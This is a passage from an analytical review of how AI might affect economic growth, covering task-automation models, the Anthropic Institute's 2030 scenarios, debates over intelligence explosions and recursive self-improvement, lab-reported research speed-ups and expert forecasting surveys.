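This step assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Our sight and balance evolved over millions of years, but we did not evolve to do long division. They also ask how much better a college graduate today would be than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and the answer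 is probably not much.

The gap is at least 3.2 points in all six sectors they study, and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. They also calculate that private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over another task. This suggests that automation did not push growth above 2 percent because it was already one of the main things keeping growth there. Each year's newly automated tasks roughly made up for the shrinking importance of tasks automated earlier.

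The measurements are much less reliable than the explanation. The finding that machines improved at least 3 points faster than people rests on ChatGPT's ratings of what machines did decades ago. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline rises to as much as 1.1, nearly all of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The theoretical point that growth fades when a fixed set of machines keeps improving does not depend on the ratings.

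### Two simulations of AI

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the same process continuing into the future, with machines helping to find new ideas as well as produce goods. In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, as it has been in the computer industry.

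Growth accelerates in both simulations because automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. But in the first simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13 percent above the old trend. It makes almost no difference over the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever.

In the computer-like simulation, growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call this explosion slow because weak links delay it for about 40 years, though many forecasters would consider 10 percent growth in 2040 very fast. The simulation's starting growth rate is also about twice that of the American economy in 2025 and early 2026.

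Growth eventually explodes if a measure of feedback exceeds 1. This measure works like the sum of returns to production and research in simpler growth models. It is 2.06 in the computer-like simulation and 0.95 in the one based on private business. Slightly faster past automation would push the second value above 1 too, but would hardly change that simulation's results before the end of the century.

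*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the large gap between economists' lower forecasts and those of AI researchers mainly to weak links, and its chief example is an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The two simulations only partly support this explanation. They use the same elasticity, so the strength of the weak links doesn't explain why one produces 2.5 percent growth and the other an explosion. The results differ because machines improve and take over tasks at different speeds. Machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year at the start of one simulation and 4 percent in the other. We cannot infer from economic history what that rate will be for AI.

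### Nordhaus's tests on newer data

William Nordhaus ran seven tests on American data up to about 2014 and found at most slow movement towards explosive growth. If explosive growth were approaching, capital's share of income should rise and productivity growth should accelerate. Newer figures for both are now available.

Capital's share of income has risen since 2000, as the theory predicts, although higher profit margins would have the same effect. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, the share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. At the pace since 2000, it would take nearly 150 years to approach 100 percent.

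Productivity shows less sign of a singularity. It has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but only at about its average rate since the 1940s. Computers' share of income has fallen by almost a third since 2000. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. The data on this share end before most of the recent boom in data centres, so the next few years of data will be a more informative test.

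Newer data therefore do not overturn Nordhaus's conclusion. However, they are weak evidence against an AI boom in the 2030s, because his tests detect trends that are already under way. Machines that could suddenly do many new tasks would not affect the figures until firms had put them to work.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

The historical record was also central to *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu about what would follow from AI that could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times the average of the past century, or about 20 percent a year per person, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

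Clancy compares research to an assembly line. Suppose that developing enough new technology for 2 percent growth requires a long list of tasks, that researchers can't skip any, and that each task takes 1 percent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines did half the tasks instantly and the displaced people did nothing else, progress would be no faster, because the other half would take as long as before. If those people retrained, twice as many would work on each remaining task, and the same progress would take half the time.

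If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the extra people available for the remaining tasks exactly offset the growing difficulty, and the economy grows at a steady 2 percent. This is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. Clancy says that for explosive growth, machines would have to take over tasks much faster than before or do all of them.

If research gets harder as technology advances, as in the research equation, Clancy's numbers imply that growth eventually settles at twice the rate at which machines take over research tasks. Taking over 5 percent a year would eventually lead to 10 percent growth. But if growth starts at 2 percent, it would take about 28 years to reach even 5 percent, assuming researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Faster automation of research would therefore raise growth quickly only if the automation were very fast.

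Besiroglu replies that AI would have to be unable to do many tasks, perhaps a quarter of the total, to prevent explosive growth. Even then, he thinks output could rise ten- to a hundredfold. The range is smaller if the tasks AI can do become free and the rest had made up a quarter of spending. Output would then rise fourfold at an elasticity of zero and 16-fold at one half. A tenfold rise needs an elasticity of about 0.4, and a hundredfold rise needs 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and treat published estimates of between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour as upper limits. At 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold. Over 20 years, that would add about 10 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary for a frontier economy but less than what Besiroglu and Clancy call explosive.

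Besiroglu argues more convincingly that AI may automate the weak links too. As other work becomes cheap, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of spending, so automating them could be very profitable. The last tasks also bring the largest gains. Once machines do 90 percent of the work for free, automating another 5 percent would double output if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, and quadruple it if the elasticity is one half. Besiroglu therefore thinks that poor substitution delays explosive growth and makes it more sudden when it comes.

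Clancy replies that firms have always had these incentives. Cranes and containers replaced dockworkers, robots replaced workers on assembly lines, and electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Rising wages made the remaining labour more expensive, and companies spent far more on research. None of this raised the growth rate. The argument that incentives will remove the bottlenecks must therefore be missing something, at least for the kinds of automation we have had so far.

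Besiroglu argues that past automation did not raise the growth rate partly because each machine automated a small piece of production and required costly changes to everything around it. Factories, for example, had to be rebuilt to use electric motors. He says AI that could do anything a person can would fit into existing jobs with fewer changes. Earlier automation also depended on human engineers, whose number grew slowly, whereas AI developers can improve a general system partly by using more computing power. He notes that the computing power used to train AI had doubled about every six months over the previous decade, and he expects there to be enough to automate 90 percent of tasks within a few decades of there being enough for the first 20 percent.

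Past automation took over some of the work of research. Jones notes that many earlier inventions did this through better scientific tools, and a modern researcher does little arithmetic by hand. But people still chose the problems, designed the experiments and interpreted the results. If AI did all three, the past would be a poor guide to the future pace of research, but if it did only some of this work, it would be another scientific tool and Clancy's assembly line would describe it well.

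Better technology also can't remove weak links that exist only because customers want a person. FAI gives the example of baristas, who earned an average of $17.47 an hour plus tips in Washington in 2023, although machines can already pour coffee. Their pay reflects the productivity of the rest of the economy, since rich customers can afford human service and cafés must compete with other employers for staff. FAI expects AI to raise growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, as it spreads in a series of S-curves, but not to keep it at 30 percent. If people's incomes rose tenfold and they spent most of the extra money on live music, personal care and waiters, growth would slow long before AI stopped gaining abilities.

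### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify these mechanisms for the next few years. It describes three paths for the American economy to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities. Its model uses an elasticity of one half and applies AI only to cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62 percent of workers. People in construction, cleaning, transport and other manual or personal work continue without AI in the model.

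| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
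| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, 2.4 percent in the modest scenario and 15.4 percent in the extreme one. The gap between the two scenarios comes from several smaller differences that multiply together. AI does 30 percent of the economy's human tasks in the extreme scenario and 4 percent in the modest one, or 7.5 times as many. The gain on each task, measured in logarithms, is 2.7 times as large. Together, these two differences make AI's direct effect on productivity about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario.

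In the extreme scenario, AI by itself raises total factor productivity by about 13 percent, as the weak-link formula predicts for gains of this size. GDP rises by 32 percent mainly because the economy also has 56 percent more capital than it would without AI. To reach that level from mid-2026, the capital stock would have to grow by about 16 percent a year. With capital worth 3.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wearing out annually, that would take more than 70 percent of the country's output, unless foreign investors paid for much of it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. The 15 percent therefore depends on an unprecedented investment boom as well as on very capable AI.

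Research contributes almost nothing in the model, because a bigger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The model also leaves out the possibility that new ideas speed up automation, so it cannot produce explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues say the model probably understates the contribution of research.

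The scenarios also differ in how quickly AI takes over human work. If we count only AI use that replaces workers and ignore new tasks, AI takes over about 0.4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year in the modest scenario, 2.4 percent in the substantial one and 9 percent in the extreme one. Jones and Tonetti estimated 1.7 percent a year for all automation since 1950. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure tasks differently, but in the extreme scenario AI replaces people at about five times the historical pace and twice the pace of the computer industry.

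Much of the gain goes to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. The higher wages are a result of cost disease, since the jobs AI cannot do become scarce and expensive.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model counts what the economy can produce but not whether people who have lost their jobs could afford to buy it. With unemployment near 12 percent, weak demand could easily reduce growth. Korinek and colleagues list this among the model's omissions, along with financial crises and political reactions. They also leave out robots, which could speed up growth by bringing machines into the other 38 percent of jobs.

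Anthropic paid for the model. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company's economics team built it, and the Anthropic Institute published it as a working paper. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a research and writing assistant, and based its starting estimate of how much work AI affects on records of how people use Claude. The team states that the views are its own. A company that sells AI benefits when people expect it to transform the economy, which is a reason to check the extreme scenario's assumptions carefully. But the paper publishes those assumptions, so readers can substitute their own numbers, and it gives equal space to a future in which AI hardly matters. The team also ran the model with the answers of 10,980 American adults, and the median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario.

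All three paths start from the same estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of the economy's human tasks in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities grow, how quickly it spreads and how much it raises productivity. Clear evidence will appear in GDP last.

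## Whether self-improving systems grow ever faster

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios each assume a pace of AI progress, but the boldest forecasts of economic growth depend on AI speeding up that pace by improving itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Sceptics reply that firms, sciences and whole economies already use what they produce to get better, yet they grow steadily or slow down.

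### Firms, empires and science

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), published by Eliezer Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. In it, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools, uses them to make better tools, and so pulls ahead of everyone else. The engineer Douglas Engelbart led a similar project in the 1960s. His team built early versions of the mouse and hypertext, partly to make its own work faster. Those inventions eventually became widespread, but the team never pulled ahead the way Hanson imagined UberTool doing. That fits Hanson's view that innovation is too scattered across the economy for one project to outgrow the rest.

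In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that self-improving systems improve linearly or along an S-curve. His examples include manufacturing robots, which can be used to make better robots, empires, which gain greater means to expand as they grow, and investors, who can make more money when they have more. He argues that progress in such systems is held back because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck or something pushes back, as rival states do against an empire.

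Chollet's main example is science, which he considers the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years. He had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers grows exponentially. He attributes this partly to the growth of knowledge, which means each generation needs longer training and each researcher covers a narrower field.

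Such a claim is hard to check because nobody has a unit for progress in physics. Chollet also says that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that a glance at world GDP refutes this, and he is right about GDP. But a sceptic about explosive growth needs only the weaker claim that self-improving systems grow at a fairly steady percentage rate, which the recent history of world GDP supports.

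Yudkowsky's better reply is that all these systems run on human minds, which nobody can copy or redesign. Each new scientist spends decades learning what earlier ones knew, whereas anyone can copy a trained program with its knowledge intact. People also combine their abilities poorly. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Feedback loops also differ enormously in speed. The chain reaction in a nuclear weapon finishes before a person could react, so the slow loops in human society are poor evidence about a loop that runs inside computers.

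Thorstad accepts a little of this. Research gets harder partly because people struggle to master a growing stock of knowledge, and machines are good at mastering it. But he thinks, as he does about chips, that most of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after earlier researchers had found the easy ones.

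The comparison with firms and sciences therefore depends on the premise that human thought did not limit their growth. Chollet states this premise for AI research, saying our brains "were never a significant bottleneck". If he is right, better artificial minds will change little. But if human thought was the scarce input, we should expect any system that depends on people to grow slowly, so the slow growth of past systems is weak evidence about a system that does not depend on them.

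In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the returns on reinvested thinking as the key issue. His rough guess is that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times as fast, while computers a thousand times as fast would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold. The first figure implies that each extra 1 percent of thinking speed brings, on average, about 0.57 percent more progress. If thinking speed rose in proportion to technology, the resulting loop would accelerate only where β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, was below 0.57. So even on guesses from a proponent of an intelligence explosion, the loop would accelerate for chips (β of 0.2) but not for the American economy as a whole (β of 3.4).

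### Two feedback loops in AI research

People have begun to measure those returns in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in the field could keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They apply the research equation to algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold.

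The rule uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms directly affect the search for further improvements because they change how hard the remaining ones are to find. In the research equation, the elasticity of the yearly addition to A with respect to A is 1 − β. When ideas get harder to find, this elasticity is below 1, and progress slows unless research effort keeps growing.

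AI that helps with research adds another loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds more improvements. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. If 1 percent better algorithms raise capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the yearly addition to A by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. They then add the two effects:

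total = (1 − β) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research)

When the total exceeds 1, a 1 percent rise in A increases the yearly addition by more than 1 percent, so the growth rate rises. The growth rate stays constant when the total is exactly 1 and falls when it is below 1. In the table, algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when the numbers of researchers and computers stop growing. Each entry is the pace of growth at that moment, as a yearly multiple.

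| Total | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.56 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4.1 | 7.1 | about 8,700 |

In the last row, efficiency becomes infinite after about four and a half years. A fairly small difference in the total therefore separates a slowdown from an explosion, which makes it hard to tell from noisy data which one to expect.

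This rule is why Good's argument fails as a proof. Fully automating research does not guarantee an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose AI does all the research, and more efficient algorithms let the same computers run proportionally more artificial researchers. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1, as with chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI systems that improve their own software would probably progress ever faster, because AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. But it measures effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Computing power for experiments has also grown very quickly, and if some of the progress came from those experiments, the return to research labor alone is lower than this comparison suggests.

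### The 15 percent threshold

To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues count researchers, experiments and AI assistance together as research effort and rewrite the condition as

r × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have staff and computing power. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A doubling of computing power goes with a rise of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. One point then takes about 15 percent more efficiency. (Percentages per point here use continuous compounding.)

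If r is 1, a lasting 15 percent rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms 15 percent better, which adds one more point. So a one-point improvement leads to another of the same size only if it raises research effort by at least 15 percent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

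No one has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not established that AI helped engineers, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Using this figure in the formula gives a total of 0.56, shown in the second row of the table above.

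With a loop of that strength, each 1 percent gain in algorithms from other sources would lead to a further gain of 0.56 percent, then 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent including the original 1 percent. AI could therefore more than double the progress that a given growth in people and computers eventually brings, but it could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They also warn that it describes tasks people do, while research needs computing power too. According to one estimate they cite, researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour has a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises effort by only about 3 percent per point.

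Other errors could have the opposite effect. Nine percent is an average over 16 points, and early models contributed little. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table holds growth in research effort constant at threefold a year.

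| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The two lowest estimates come from a single study of both small models and the largest ones. Like the threefold figure, they cover only the main stage of training. The tenfold estimate covers all stages, and if it is right, 9 percent per point is already enough. The calibration is useful for identifying what needs measuring, but it is fairly weak evidence that no acceleration is under way. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing and could pass the threshold soon.

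### What could weaken the loop

Even if the total passed 1, it might not stay there. New ideas in AI need testing, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent to train the models it released. If a thousand artificial researchers must share the same machines, most will be waiting for results. No one knows how far careful thought can replace experiments, and the one attempt to estimate this from companies' spending was inconclusive.

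The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on scale. Some improvements help large models a lot and small ones little, so automated researchers could discover excellent methods that nobody has enough computing power to use. In the extreme case, capability stops rising once the algorithms need more computing power than is available. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models only because they expected computing power to keep growing, in which case they would find other methods if it stopped.

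A shortage of data could also limit self-improvement, because a model learns little about a skill missing from its training material. Some researchers attribute most of what looks like algorithmic progress to better data. Filtering bad text out of a training set gives a one-time gain, but AI systems might help write new exercises for later models. The need for human judgement is another limit as long as AI lacks "taste", the sense of which problems are worth working on.

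AI training can have weak links too. If training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models self-improvement like the spread of a disease. His reproduction number is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements multiply from one generation of AI to the next. It falls as available ideas run out, unless a major discovery opens up new ones.

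In this model, the pace of progress is a poor sign of whether the loop sustains itself. A company can progress quickly by buying more computers while its reproduction number is below 1, and a process whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.5 units at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which a measurement inside one company could miss.

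Revenue creates another feedback loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for the computers and data that make AI better still. This already happens at individual companies. It relieves the shortage of computing power, but it works more slowly than changing a program and depends on people outside the company. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

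### How explosive an explosion could be

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the equations that make AI infinitely capable at a finite date. In the usual models, growth turns from exponential to hyperbolic as soon as the exponent on A exceeds 1, even at 1.001. Ord shows that growth can also fall between the two. If the improvement per year is proportional to A × log(A), growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. This could happen if A counts artificial researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows.

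A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes a pessimistic case in which improvement per year rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after T years then grows like T × log(T), so it is 20 times higher after 100 years than after 10, compared with 10 times higher under linear growth. The post calls such diminishing returns plausible because they appear in computer chess. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and Ord points out that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. A forecast based on the shape of a capability curve therefore also has to justify its choice of scale.

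Ord's main objection is that the usual equations let each improvement speed up research immediately, when in practice someone must first design, train and test the next system. He calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A squared per year. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If the generation time is one year, so that A squared is added once a year, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. A then grows much faster than exponentially but always remains finite.

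The loop can reach infinity at a finite date only if it completes infinitely many cycles before then. The cycles must therefore shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite, as the doublings do when researchers run on the chips they improve. Even a constant gain per cycle is then enough. But if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, the loop cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per cycle.

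Ord thinks such a limit is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Speeding up only the fast steps would soon stop helping. Thorstad describes a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. All the remaining growth would have to happen in about three days, which is too short to train a new model.

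Ord expects progress to speed up as AI shortens the time needed to produce each new generation of systems, continue at a fast exponential pace once that time can fall no further, and level off as the systems approach some limit on what they can do. This is more believable than infinite growth, but it is still fast. If each generation doubled capability and the generation time fell from twelve months to one, annual growth in capability would rise from twofold to 4,096-fold. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

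A total above 1 today is evidence of an explosion but cannot confirm one, because whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on the whole future relationship between capability and improvement. For example, growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third would look explosive, but that pattern can continue forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. For economic forecasts, how long the fast phase lasts matters more than whether growth would eventually reach infinity.

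### What the laboratories report

AI companies have the best data on how much AI speeds up research, but they have published little that fits the theory. Cunningham and colleagues collect what is available. The last column of the table applies their 16-point rise to each gain, as if all of it were extra research effort. The periods do not match exactly, so the results are only approximate.

| Evidence | Reported gain | Implied gain per point |
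|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR | 1.4 to 2 times | 2–4% |
| Anthropic staff on their own productivity | About 4 times | 9% |
| Code that Anthropic's engineers add per day | About 8 times | 13% |
| Gain needed to reach the threshold | About 12 times | 15% |

Even the most generous measure falls short on average, and it counts lines of code, which AI can produce in large numbers without improving the next model. The survey answers are also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them and may compare their work now with work they would never have attempted without AI. An engineer who uses AI to build ten minor tools nobody asked for may feel far more productive, even though the next model arrives no sooner.

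Tests of research judgement are harder to inflate. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared decisions that human researchers and Claude made in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. This is good evidence that AI is acquiring some of the judgement that might otherwise be a bottleneck, but the win rate doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

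The companies' published tests also show uneven ability. Models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they still mostly fail at complex debugging. Progress on optimisation is easy to score, but it is also limited, because a program already running at half its maximum possible speed can only become twice as fast.

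In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. The company is unlikely to have moved so much computing power to AI assistance if it saw no benefit. But the increase means that research effort has been growing faster than the calibration assumes. If algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, r is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 percent.

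Experiments would provide better evidence. A laboratory could randomly assign teams the newest model or the previous one and compare how much they improved the next system. Cunningham and colleagues ask for this, and for yearly figures on how much companies spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance. More modestly, managers could estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. These figures would narrow the range for the threshold far more than another productivity survey would.

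### Narrow skill and the wider economy

AI research needs only some abilities, mainly programming, mathematics and experimental design, whereas the economy also needs people who can look after patients, negotiate contracts and repair roofs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output. The feedback loop runs only through narrow capability, so even if it passes the threshold, it could accelerate for years while broad capability improves at its old pace.

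They think this is the more likely result in the near term, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. A computer can test whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, but no quick test exists for whether a lesson was well taught or a merger was wise. In a narrow acceleration, AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and find new materials by simulation while most offices change slowly.

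Algorithms could improve explosively with only a small effect on economic output. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first tenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises output by 2 percent, the next by 1 percent, the next by half a percent, and so on, because the tasks that still need people depend less and less on better algorithms. Suppose also that the first improvement takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Algorithmic efficiency would become infinite after two years, but the economy would be only about 4 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is about 2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

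Ord finds the same gap in measures of AI progress. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. A system that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn a new job from a few weeks' experience or do original work. Time horizons could therefore rise sharply without a comparable increase in AI's value to most employers.

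Narrow progress could also become broad if an AI system that was good only at AI research discovered how to build models that learn from a few examples, as people do, or that keep learning while they work. Such models could learn many jobs that have no clear measure of success. But faster optimisation of existing methods might not produce that kind of discovery.

AI capabilities affect output only once firms adopt them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI improved very quickly during those years, so large gains in capability have so far had little measurable effect on most firms.

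## What economists, forecasters and AI developers expect

Nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI over the past three years, but that is weak evidence about the next twenty. A growth forecast combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how capable AI would affect the economy, and most forecasters publish only the combined number. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the two guesses separately.

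A survey that ran between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those who didn't, though adjusting for experience and region hardly changed the results.

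Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

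The table gives the median forecasts for annual GDP growth. The brackets show the medians of respondents' 10th and 90th percentile forecasts.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI specialists | 16% | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
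| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The economists are more optimistic than most official and private forecasters, who expect growth of about 2 percent a year for the rest of this decade. But even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s is only 3.5 percent a year, less than the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. They expect slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political turmoil to hold growth back.

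The forecasts for 2025–29 are little guide to the effects of very capable AI, because that period ends before the rapid scenario's deadline. Even in that scenario, AI is only guaranteed to cost no more than people. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, artificial workers that cost 150,000 dollars each to build, roughly what an American earns in two or three years, produced growth of just 2.5 percent. A forecast of modest growth is therefore defensible for the first years after 2030, but harder to defend for the late 2040s. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, the same artificial worker would cost a sixty-fourth as much by 2045. For growth to be only 3.5 percent then, bottlenecks would have to remain after fifteen years of investment in removing them.

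Many respondents also seem not to have accepted the scenario as written. According to Karger and colleagues, these respondents usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The 3.5 percent figure may therefore partly reflect forecasts for a world without capable robots.

### Forecasts that start from past growth

Four very different groups all forecast growth of about 2.5 percent for the next few years. Their agreement is less impressive than if they had reached the number separately, because the survey displayed past growth prominently beside the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Superforecasters cited historical growth more than any other reason. It was also one of the most common reasons among economists, and several of their other reasons, such as the decades that electricity took to spread,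 come from the same history.

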